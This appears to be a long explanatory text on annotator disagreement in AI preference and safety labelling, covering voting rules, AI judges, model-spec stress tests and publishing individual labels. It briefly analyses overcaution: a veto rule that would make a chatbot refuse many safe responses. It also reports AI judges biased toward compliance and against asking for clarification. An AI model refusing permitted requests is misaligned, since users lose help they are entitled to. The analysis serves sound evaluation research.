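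A share of 1.7% can correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. With two equally large groups and opinion near 50/50, the share of variation explained is the square of the gap between them, so 1.7% corresponds to a gap of about 13 points. For example, 56.5% of one group and 43.5% of the other might call a response unsafe. A developer would want to know about that gap, but anyone who used it to guess one person's label would be right only 56.5% of the time.

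Wang and colleagues found that demographic information didn't consistently help language models predict individual labels but did improve their estimates for whole groups and populations. Averaging largely cancels out differences between individuals but preserves differences between groups. Part of the improvement may also arise because the profiles make the model's answers vary. Without them, a model may give the same yes-or-no answer for every annotator, so its average will be near 0% or 100%. Varied answers move the average towards the middle, which can reduce the error even if the model has the group differences wrong. Shuffling the profiles, as was done with the groups in the 2023 experiment, would test this explanation.

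*Beyond Consensus* reports that group identity influences labels mainly in socially charged tasks, and not consistently in tasks such as judging sentiment or word similarity. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to the tweets, yet it estimates that the odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for White annotators. If a White annotator had a 20% chance of labeling a tweet sexist, a Black annotator would have a 58% chance.

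Small groups also give noisy estimates. DICES kept only 13 multiracial annotators, so if half of them call a conversation unsafe, the true share among multiracial people could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Even with the 23 Black and 25 White annotators, the two groups would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points on a conversation for the gap to be unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing people more finely, say by age, gender and religion together, leaves even fewer respondents for each estimate.

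A typical panel has at most one member of a small group, and it is also a mistake to assume that her judgment represents the group's. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) gives the example of a remark that something was "still not as scary as autism". Two people aged 18 to 24 rated it 5 out of 5 for offensiveness. Most people aged 45 and over rated it 1, but one person in their fifties rated it 5. If that person had been the only older annotator, the team would have wrongly concluded that older people found the remark highly offensive.

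### Predicting what the targeted group thinks

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge statements that may demean the group. They bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience. Since a panel may contain few or none of them, the researchers built a system to estimate their view.

One model identifies the group a comment targets. Another predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, based on her demographics and her answers to a short survey about online content. The system then predicts ratings for annotators in the targeted group. If these ratings are much higher than the majority's, a moderator can look at the comment again.

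| Average error when predicting | From the text alone | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| A targeted person's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The targeted group's average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| The same, where the group was at least somewhat offended | 0.96 | 0.80 |

An error of 0.80 is large on this scale. If the targeted group rates a comment at 1.5, the system could easily predict 0.7 and fail to flag it. In a manual check of 100 comments, the system identified the targeted groups exactly in 58 and at least partly in 81.

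The improvement seems to contradict Orlikowski and colleagues, who used the same toxicity labels. The model may have learned to recognise individual annotators, which could explain the difference. The profiles were so detailed that fewer than 9% fitted more than one annotator, and splitting the data by comment allowed the same annotator to appear in both training and testing. However, adding an explicit code for each profile made the predictions worse, which Fleisig and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty with information that isn't meaningful text.

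The survey answers alone reduced the error to 0.79, as much as all the demographic details did. The most useful single question was whether the annotator thought toxic posts were a problem. A team could therefore ask about relevant opinions and experiences and collect less sensitive personal data.

Fleisig and colleagues also predict how much members of the targeted group disagree with one another, so that nobody mistakes the average for a unanimous view. They recommend using the system to find comments that need more human judgment, not to replace annotators from the group.

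### Answers that most people would have accepted

A vote can also discard an answer that most annotators approve of. Suppose the three people who prefer the long necklace answer would also accept the short one, while the two who prefer the short one find the long one useless. In a forced choice, the long answer wins three votes to two. If the team instead asks which answers are acceptable, the short one gets five votes and the long one three.

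Chua and colleagues designed *Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study described earlier, to detect such cases. They took topics from local forums and social media, used a language model to turn them into prompts, and had three models each write a response. Participants gave a short reason each time they accepted or rejected a response.

Several responses had majority approval on 79% of the 107 prompts, and picking one winner discards the others. This makes some responses look much less popular than they are. The responses in position C won only 14 prompts, but a majority approved them on 73. Those in position A won 57 and had majority approval on 79. However, 44 prompts had a tie for first place, and if the software broke ties alphabetically, that would explain some of A's lead.

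Participants' reasons suggest that the discarded answers had merit. On whether a private company should use the Malay language, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate communication. Two also accepted an answer that explained the tension with national identity, but a rule that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would discard it.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority approval. The study therefore shows that participants found most responses acceptable, which is enough to show that a forced choice hides information. It doesn't show that they agreed on which responses were acceptable, so "consensus" is too strong a word.

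### When one warning in five is enough

Even a warning that is probably wrong can justify action if ignoring it would be costly. Let p be the probability that a response is dangerous, M the cost of missing a dangerous response, and R the cost of refusing a safe one. Refusing is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (R + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is better whenever a response has more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

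But p can be far from 20% when one of five annotators flags a response. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are dangerous. The danger is easy to overlook, so each annotator independently flags only 40% of the dangerous responses, along with 5% of the safe ones. A response with one flag then has about a 6% chance of being dangerous. With two flags the chance is 46%, and with three it is 91%. A majority vote therefore flags a response only when the chance of danger is at least 91%.

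| Refuse if flagged by at least | Dangerous responses missed | Safe responses refused | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 4 | 215 | 293 | 234 |
| Two annotators | 17 | 21 | 358 | 106 |
| Three annotators | 34 | 1 | 684 | 172 |

If a needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm, acting on a single warning is best when a miss counts as 20, and waiting for two warnings is best when a miss counts as 5. The majority rule is never the best choice here.

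The chance that an answer is dangerous also depends on who flags it. If the single flag comes from a nurse who catches 90% of dangerous medical answers and wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones, that chance is 27% instead of 6%, even though the count is one in five in both cases.

One objection is that this gives any small group a veto. If the developer refused a response whenever any of DIVE's 30 demographic groups objected, and each group independently objected to just 2% of safe responses, the chatbot would refuse 45% of safe responses. Oesterling and colleagues' proposal carries this risk because it adds underrepresented groups' rules to the majority's, and the added rules can only make more responses count as unsafe. The max-min training objective described earlier also gives small groups a lot of power. Refusals can also harm minorities. If some annotators disapprove of any answer about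 contraception, a veto hurts the users who need that information.

The argument that some errors are worse than others answers this only when a dissenting label is evidence of harm. The nurse's label is evidence of harm because she noticed something the others missed. The woman who objects to gambling agrees with her colleagues about what the response does, so her label isn't evidence of a danger they missed. The joke about deaf people is a harder case because the insult may itself be the harm, and somebody has to weigh it against other people's freedom to hear the joke. Hearing from more deaf people would at least show whether the annotator's reaction is common.

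A developer can limit the veto by letting a single warning trigger a review instead of a refusal, much as Fleisig and colleagues suggest for comments. In the example above, reviewers would check 261 of the 1,000 responses. If each check costs 0.2 and the reviewers make no mistakes, the total cost is about 130 instead of 293, and no safe response is refused.

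## Disagreement among AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that labels or scores outputs in place of a person. AI judges make repeated labels very cheap. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges each rated 6,400 responses, for a total of $4.46. At that price, the 5,000 labels in the invented batch would cost less than $2.

Their value depends on whether the judges make independent mistakes. If five people are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If a model gets the same 20% of pairs wrong every time, five of its labels are no better than one. Between these extremes, n labels whose errors have a correlation of r carry about as much information as

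n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent labels. With r = 0.5, five labels are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are still worth less than two.

When a model judges the same example several times, it can repeat the same error. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, Qwen3 8B decided six times whether each of 677 examples broke a written policy. The researchers varied the randomness of its answers to encourage disagreement, but all six matched on about 90% of the examples. About 12% of these unanimous verdicts (76 examples) were wrong. If each answer had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, all six would be wrong on about one example in 88,000. Some of the 76 may be mistakes in the reference labels, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

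Five human annotators haven't all learned from the same training run, although people also share errors, as the two annotators did when they misfiled the same Arabic posts about anxiety.

Adding a second AI judge helps only if it has different biases. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a small model several times, each time with a different judge supplying the reward. GPT-4o-mini graded each version's answers to the medical questions in HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regraded them.

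| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |

The two versions trained with OpenAI judges lost the most when the grader changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini probably both reward some qualities that GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't, so a team that used one OpenAI judge to check the other would overestimate how reliable its labels are.

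### Pairs on which people split

Zhang and colleagues also tested how an AI judge handles pairs of responses that people disagree about. They used the judging instructions from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which allow ties, and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
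| Strongly diverging | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about diverging pairs as about agreed ones. It named a winner less often when annotators saw a tie, so its decisiveness reflected some of their indifference but none of their disagreement. On HelpSteer2, it was 7 points less decisive about diverging pairs. If the test used the same 500 pairs as the reward-model experiments, only about 120 were diverging, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap also disappears for strongly diverging pairs.

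An AI judge can reasonably name a winner, since a single human annotator would usually do the same regardless of what the other annotators thought. But it is a mistake to treat one judge's verdict as a panel's.

The judge also favoured certain kinds of response. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it preferred the one that encouraged professional help 77% of the time. A refusal that clearly stated the model's inability to comply won 22% of the time. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. Both are reasonable ways to handle an unclear request, but a developer who optimised for this judge would end up with a chatbot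 that rarely asks for clarification.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' prompts. They used their reward model of the five separate scores to estimate how divisive each prompt was, based on answers from five leading models, and read the 50 prompts with the highest estimates. In 21 of them, the models' answers differed over whether to comply, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another 8 prompts were underspecified. In 6 of these, one model had asked for clarification, and its response lost in 5 of the 6.

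With so few cases, five losses out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The result of 21 out of 21 is firmer and suggests a rate of at least about 85% on prompts like these. At least 21 of the 50 prompts showed neither problem, and nobody read a random sample for comparison, so we don't know how well the reward model picks out divisive prompts.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. They argue that a model shouldn't lose points on these benchmarks for following a consistent policy that its developer chose, such as refusing whenever anybody would consider an answer unsafe.

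But removing the prompts hides how models behave on them. If one chatbot complied with all 21 disputed requests and another refused them all, the two could get identical scores, and a customer choosing between them wouldn't see the difference. It would be better to move these prompts to a separate test that reports how often each model complies, refuses or asks a question, without ranking the models.

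### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

Liu, Harrington and colleagues use disagreement between judges to filter training data. Their model writes eight responses to each question, and two judges rate every response from 1 to 5 against a rubric written for that question. Training makes responses with above-average ratings more likely and the others less likely.

The filter divides the gap between the two judges' ratings by 4, the largest possible gap. At a threshold of 0.30, it drops responses on which the judges differ by more than 1.2 points. It drops a response by replacing its reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group, so that it pushes the model in neither direction.

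The table shows HealthBench scores for two pairs of judges. The researchers tested the pairs on different subsets of questions, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Threshold | GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Responses dropped, Gemini pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.331 | 0.314 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 0.337 | 0.273 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.330 | 5% |
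| 0.25 | 0.235 | 0.301 | 9% |
| 0.15 | – | 0.251 | 14% |

With the first pair, the 0.30 threshold raised the score from 0.331 to 0.365, but the slightly stricter 0.25 threshold lowered it to 0.235. That is below the 0.257 that the untrained model scored on the full English test. Liu, Harrington and colleagues conclude that a filter this strict removes too much of the training signal.

That explanation doesn't fit the Gemini pair, where dropping 2% of responses lowered the score by 4 points but dropping 5% raised it by almost 2. A more likely explanation is that results vary a lot between training runs. The HealthBench scores appear to come from one run per setting, and the published confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test questions.

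Other results in the paper also suggest a smaller benefit. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge only filtered, the score rose from 33.9 to 34.2 out of 100. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, with five runs per setting, the best filtered version scored 0.412 and the best single-judge version scored 0.406. The researchers acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant.

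The dropped responses show why the judges disagreed. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Since the rubric was explicit, the high rating was wrong, and the filter discarded the correct low rating along with it.

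Across four training runs with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek models, the filter dropped about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. Disagreement this one-sided comes from a difference in strictness. A team could remove much of it by adjusting for each judge's average rating or by having the judges check essential rubric items one at a time.

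Dropping disputed responses can also harm safety. Liu, Harrington and colleagues point out that the filter may remove a case in which one judge, like the nurse who alone recognises an overdose, correctly flags a danger that the other misses.

### Keeping examples on which a model contradicts itself

The Meta study seems to recommend the opposite. The researchers had Qwen3 8B answer each of their 677 examples six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and in disagreement if the answers were mixed. They then trained the model on different subsets. The table gives F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that are correct.

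| Training examples | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.88 |

Training on 61 examples worked about as well as training on all 677, with almost identical confidence intervals, so the smaller set isn't demonstrably better. Liu, Lu and colleagues write that removing hard examples consistently improves performance, but removing only the hard examples lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86. The experiment covers one task, and the reported group sizes add up to 703 instead of 677.

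The advantage of mixed examples follows from the training method, which is the same kind that Liu, Harrington and colleagues used. It compares several answers to one question:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If every answer in the group is correct, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if every answer is wrong. Only a mixture tells the model which answers to make more likely. (Meta also rewarded other things, such as the quality of the reasoning, so easy and hard examples weren't entirely useless.)

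The two studies are compatible because they measure disagreement in different places. At Meta, the model in training gave conflicting answers, but it could learn from them because the researchers had a reference label showing which were right. In *Judging the Judges*, the graders disagreed with each other, so the reward itself was in doubt, and conflicting grades don't show a model how to improve.

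A team could therefore use both methods, keeping questions on which the model's answers vary in quality and leaving out individual answers whose quality the judges can't settle. For the 120 close pairs in the invented batch, the Meta method works only where the team has a trustworthy label. If a judge changes its verdict on the necklace pair from one sample to the next, the judge has no correct answer to learn.

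### Using disagreement to find unclear rules

A team can also use disagreement between models to test its rubric before paying people to apply it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to OpenAI's model spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization". Language models then wrote more than 410,000 user requests that each put one pair in conflict. In one request, a user about to address her company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

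Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude Opus 4 scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, for whichever value gave the larger figure. A standard deviation of 1.5 or more counted as high. It is 1.5 when half the answers score 5 and half score 2.

Three AI judges then decided by majority vote whether answers from five OpenAI models followed the spec. The table covers 1,000 requests of each kind, and an answer the judges called ambiguous counts as a failure.

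| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues focus on the last column. If five models give very different answers and none complies, perhaps no answer could. All five failed 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed, but failures of every kind were more common on those requests. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random set and 6.2% in the high-disagreement set. Looking for disagreement is clearly a way to find requests that are hard to answer within the rules, but someone still has to read them to see whether the rules are at fault.

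Some of the examples do point to gaps in the spec. On a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view, but the rule doesn't say what would be objective here. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused, but only some suggested safer alternatives. All of them passed, so the spec gives no reason to prefer the more useful answers.

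Any two of the three AI judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and kappa across all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the resulting curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. A sentence in the spec saying whether omissions can count as inaccuracies would settle this case.

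Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter than o3, flagging 48.1% of answers compared with 35.5%, but this explains only part of their disagreement. By a rough calculation, Claude alone flagged about 22% of the answers and o3 alone flagged about 10%. In *Judging the Judges*, nearly all the disagreement was in one direction. A team can make the same comparison between its own judges. If one judge is nearly always harsher, the team should adjust the judges. If each is often the harsher one, it should look at the wording of the rule.

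He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested rules one at a time. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. They measured disagreement by entropy:

entropy = −(sum over verdicts of p × ln p)

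Here p is the share of judges who gave a particular verdict. Entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if they split four to one, and 0.67 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. At least one dissented on over 85% of conversations for two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

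The researchers may have caused some of this disagreement by rewording the principles. Under the original principles, a judge chooses the response that is better in some respect, such as the one that most supports freedom and equality. Under the reworded versions, every response "must" support freedom and equality. It isn't clear whether a pancake recipe complies with that, although a judge could still say which of two recipes is no worse.

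For the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues then told the judges how to interpret the text, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tried twelve such instructions on 5,000 conversations. For every rule, entropy was highest or close to highest when the judges had no instruction. Many instructions helped with a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. He and colleagues also report that automatically rewriting ambiguous rules made verdicts more consistent.

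On average, all five judges leaned towards broad readings, and neither entropy nor kappa can detect a lean they share. If every judge reads "harm" to include hurt feelings but the author meant only physical injury, the rule will look clear. AI judges are therefore useful for finding rules that need revision, but only people can confirm that the remaining rules mean what their author intended.

### Can models predict how people will split?

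If a model could predict what share of people would choose each answer, a team could save much of the cost of repeated annotation. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests this on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and the preferences in HelpSteer2. It compares ordinary chat models with reasoning models, across sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code.

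To predict how annotators will divide over a label, one can sample ten answers from a model and count them, or ask the model directly what share of annotators would choose each label. Asking directly came closer to the human shares in 92.5% of 120 comparisons. Repeated samples mostly show how much the model's own answer varies, rather than how people divide.

The researchers also calculated the correlation between predicted and real disagreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. They measured disagreement on each item as p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who chose one label. The table shows the best result for each type of model when its instructions included no worked examples.

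| Predictor | HelpSteer2 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.183 | 0.461 |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.399 |
| Reasoning model | 0.188 | 0.426 |
| Small model trained on human labels | 0.020 | 0.554 |

On preference data, the best correlation was 0.230, so even the best predictions explained only about 5% of the variation in disagreement. Disagreement about hate speech was easier to predict, especially for a small model trained on thousands of human labels.

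Reasoning models did worst on items where people were closely divided. They beat chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons on these items, and longer reasoning rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions. They found the reasoning models mostly reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models took more account of differences between people.

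The test on closely divided items was not very demanding, because it included only items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority. A program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 percentage points, and by 10 for a three-to-two split. On HelpSteer2, the best chat or reasoning model was off by 18. The small models trained on human labels were off by only 9 to 11, which Ni and colleagues take as evidence that human labels are valuable. But those models could barely tell disputed HelpSteer2 pairs from agreed ones, so they may have just learned to guess near 50%.

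The models in this study date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict better. A team that wants to rely on such predictions should first test them on a few hundred of its own pairs, each labeled by several people, and compare the results with a constant guess.

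## Choosing what to do with each disputed item, and recording the choice

Once a team has found a likely cause of a dispute, it has to decide what to do with the labels, whether to keep the item, and whether to change the rubric.

| Cause | Labels | Item | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Correct the wrong label, with the original on file | Keep | Leave alone |
| Inattentive annotator | Set aside everything she labelled in the affected period and collect new labels | Keep | Leave alone |
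| Unclear rule | Collect new labels under the new wording | Keep | Rewrite, then recheck earlier items |
| Underspecified prompt | Collect new labels if someone can repair the prompt | Add the missing context or mark as ambiguous | Say what to assume |
| Superior knowledge | Check the fact and adopt the right answer, however few people gave it | Keep | Say which items need an expert |
| Stable difference of opinion | Keep them all | Keep | Rule-based: settle the point or declare it open. Own-view: leave alone |
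| Cause unknown | Keep them all | Keep, marked "cause unknown" | Leave alone until a pattern appears |

Correcting a slip loses no information about the response. A reviewer can make the correction under rule-based labelling, but under own-view labelling only the annotator knows what she prefers, so the team has to show her the pair again without revealing how the others voted. In *EVENT5Ws* (2026), a dataset of events described in documents, by contrast, if two of three annotators agree, the third sees their labels and tries again. If she still disagrees, an expert chooses the label. Seeing the other labels may help her find a phrase she overlooked, but if she were labelling preferences, her second answer would partly measure how readily she gives in.

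The team should set aside all of an inattentive annotator's labels, because the ones that match the majority are as accidental as the ones that don't. Evidence of inattention should come from repeats or catch items, not from low agreement alone. Ghafouri and colleagues would also exclude or downweight labels from people who had no real preference. Harvey and colleagues add a case unrelated to quality, where the annotator doesn't belong to the population the developer wanted to ask.

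When a rule is unclear, annotators have answered different questions, so counting their votes makes little sense. Spurthi Tallam, an engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because it is accurate, and another fails it because a citizen would apply too late. If the rubric doesn't cover deadlines, Tallam advises updating it and rechecking earlier batches, where reviewers may have passed the same omission unanimously. When a task asks for annotators' own views, the team can clarify the question but shouldn't suggest an answer.

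Annotators can't supply information that a prompt leaves out, however careful they are. For items that nobody can repair, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording a set of possible labels or an explicit "ambiguous" state instead of inventing a single value.

If the nurse is right about the dose, her label stands, because votes can't settle a fact. Under own-view labelling, the team should tell the other four annotators about the dose and ask them to label the item again, because they based their preference on a mistake.

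An own-view task is meant to collect stable differences between annotators, but when annotators are applying a rule, somebody may have to choose one answer. Tallam's example is a customer-service bot that could offer a refund at once or suggest repairs first. The company should decide which, not a majority of a contractor's annotators. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) similarly recommends tighter definitions and tie-breakers for rule-based tasks, and several labels or perspectives per item for own-view tasks.

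Whether the developer may overrule a considered label depends on why it asked for the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment, in which case the designers may overrule them freely. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority as a representative panel, whose decisions give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree. The nurse provides evidence, so the developer needs a better reason than its own opinion to overrule her.

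If the cause of a disagreement is unknown, deleting the labels could remove a genuine view, while keeping them has almost no downside. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark in which three annotators name the emotion in a short scenario, used low agreement to trigger expert review rather than deletion. The expert examined 47 of the 300 scenarios. When there was no principled way to settle one, the expert chose the label that best fitted the annotators' other ratings and flagged the scenario as ambiguous.

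### The last 120 pairs

In the invented batch, 120 pairs still split three to two. The team checks the facts, collects the annotators' reasons and asks them to judge the pairs again. It traces 25 of the splits to annotators who missed a factual mistake in a response. The two annotators in the minority missed it in 18 pairs, and the three in the majority missed it in the other 7. After correction, the team counts all 25 pairs as unanimous, and the winner changes in those 7.

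On the other 95 pairs, annotators read the rubric the same way and stand by their labels. For instance, a user asks how often to water basil, and one response adds advice on repotting. Three annotators find the advice useful and two consider it padding. The rubric's owner decides not to write a rule about this, because users will differ too.

Nobody has investigated the 280 pairs that split four to one, so the team marks their cause as unknown and keeps the labels. That leaves 470 minority labels, and the team could build three datasets.

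| Dataset | Pairs | What it teaches a reward model | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1,000 | A three-to-two win is as clear as a unanimous one | All 470 minority labels |
| Disputed pairs dropped | 905 | Clear wins on the remaining pairs, nothing about the other 95 | The questions that divided people most, and 280 minority labels on the rest |
| Vote shares kept | 1,000 | The winner has 60%, 80% or 100% support | Who dissented, why and how strongly |

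Suppose everyone the developer could have asked would split 60/40 on each of the 95 pairs. A three-to-two vote would then favour the less popular response 40% of the time, so about 38 of the 95 majority labels would be wrong. Vote shares would favour the same wrong responses, but would train the reward model to score them only slightly higher. Dropping the 95 pairs avoids these errors but discards 475 labels, 285 of which agreed with the majority. Dropping every pair with any dissent would leave only 625 pairs.

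Vote shares are the best choice here, because the team has already corrected the errors it found and has good evidence that the remaining close splits are real. Vote shares alone don't make a chatbot reflect the split, however. If the company had settled the repotting question by rule, the label that follows from the rule would be the better choice for training. Whichever version it trains on, the team should store the individual labels, because it can produce all three datasets from them but can't recover them from any of the three.

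### What to record

An outsider who wants to check the work needs:

- every original label, tie and skip, with a code for the annotator, the date and the rubric version
- the full text of each rubric version, including the exact question
- the count of each split, raw agreement and kappa, before and after every step
- the number of labels, items and people removed at each step, with the reason
- for each settled dispute, the old and new labels, the suspected cause, who decided, and whether that person had seen the votes
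- how the team recruited, screened, trained and paid annotators

For the invented batch, the agreement record would look like this:

| Stage | Pairs | Five to nothing | Four to one | Three to two | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 1,000 | 500 | 280 | 220 | 0.756 | 0.51 |
| New rubric | 1,000 | 600 | 280 | 120 | 0.816 | 0.63 |
| 25 pairs corrected | 1,000 | 625 | 280 | 95 | 0.831 | 0.66 |
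| 95 pairs dropped | 905 | 625 | 280 | 0 | 0.876 | 0.75 |

The rise to 0.63 came from new annotators who labelled independently. The team's edits produced the rise to 0.66, and the jump to 0.75 would come only from leaving out the hard pairs. A reader who saw only the 0.75 would think the annotators had agreed much more than they did.

The record of these choices can be short. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, reports that all three annotators disagreed on 152 of 3,600 items and that a senior researcher settled them. Another 57 of 1,500 items had passed one check and failed the next. The team removed 21 because the question didn't test the intended risk, and kept the other 36 with a flag because they fit more than one category.

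### Publishing individual labels

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) describe four levels of openness for published labels: one merged label per item, the share of votes for each label, every annotator's labels under an anonymous code, or those labels plus information about the annotators' backgrounds. They urge developers to publish individual labels, preferably anonymously, and to add background information when they can do so responsibly.

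Their reason is that a merged label can represent some annotators far better than others. In the Reddit emotion data described earlier, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. In a sentiment dataset, average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. Some of the low scores may come from careless work, and kappa also drops when a label is rare, as disgust may well be. Investigating either explanation requires the individual labels.

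The main argument against publishing them is privacy. Replacing names with the codes that a crowdwork platform already uses isn't enough. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) warns that Amazon used the same identifier for a worker's Mechanical Turk account and her other Amazon activity, so searching the web for that identifier could lead to her product reviews. For *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about faces, annotators instead each received a new random code and consented to having details such as their age and nationality published.

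Even a random code links everything that one person labelled. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries chatted with a model about something related to their values and chose the responses they personally preferred. The median participant made 67 comparisons. Anyone who identified the person behind a code would learn a lot about that person's opinions. Background details make people easier to identify, since most of the detailed profiles in Fleisig and colleagues' toxicity data fitted only one person.

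However, the codes are useful without the backgrounds. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) models individual annotators from their codes and labels alone, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that collecting more information about annotators can be irrelevant and violate their privacy. A sensible default is therefore to publish labels under random codes, check written reasons for identifying details, and report backgrounds only as totals for large groups. Outsiders then can't test whether a group's members were outvoted, so the team should run that comparison itself and publish the result, or give researchers controlled access to the full data.

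Annotators should know about the release before they start. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, a set of questions for documenting crowdsourced datasets, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) also ask whether annotators can withdraw their data later. To allow withdrawal, the team has to keep a private list that matches codes to people. It should store the list apart from the labels and delete it when the withdrawal period ends.

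### How often researchers disclose this

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers in which people judged long texts written by a model. The papers came from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025.

| Information | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Instructions to annotators | 51.8% |
| An agreement figure | 46.1% |
| How disagreements were resolved | 30.5% |
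| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17.0% |
| Any filtering of the labels | 5.7% |

Among papers that explained how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the labels and 17% had annotators reach a consensus.

Some of the gaps are reasonable. A paper with one annotator has no agreement to report, and a team that did no filtering may not mention it. But among papers that reported more than one annotator, only 51% gave an agreement figure. Mei and colleagues also gave credit for any information, however inadequate, so the table makes the papers' reporting look better than it was.

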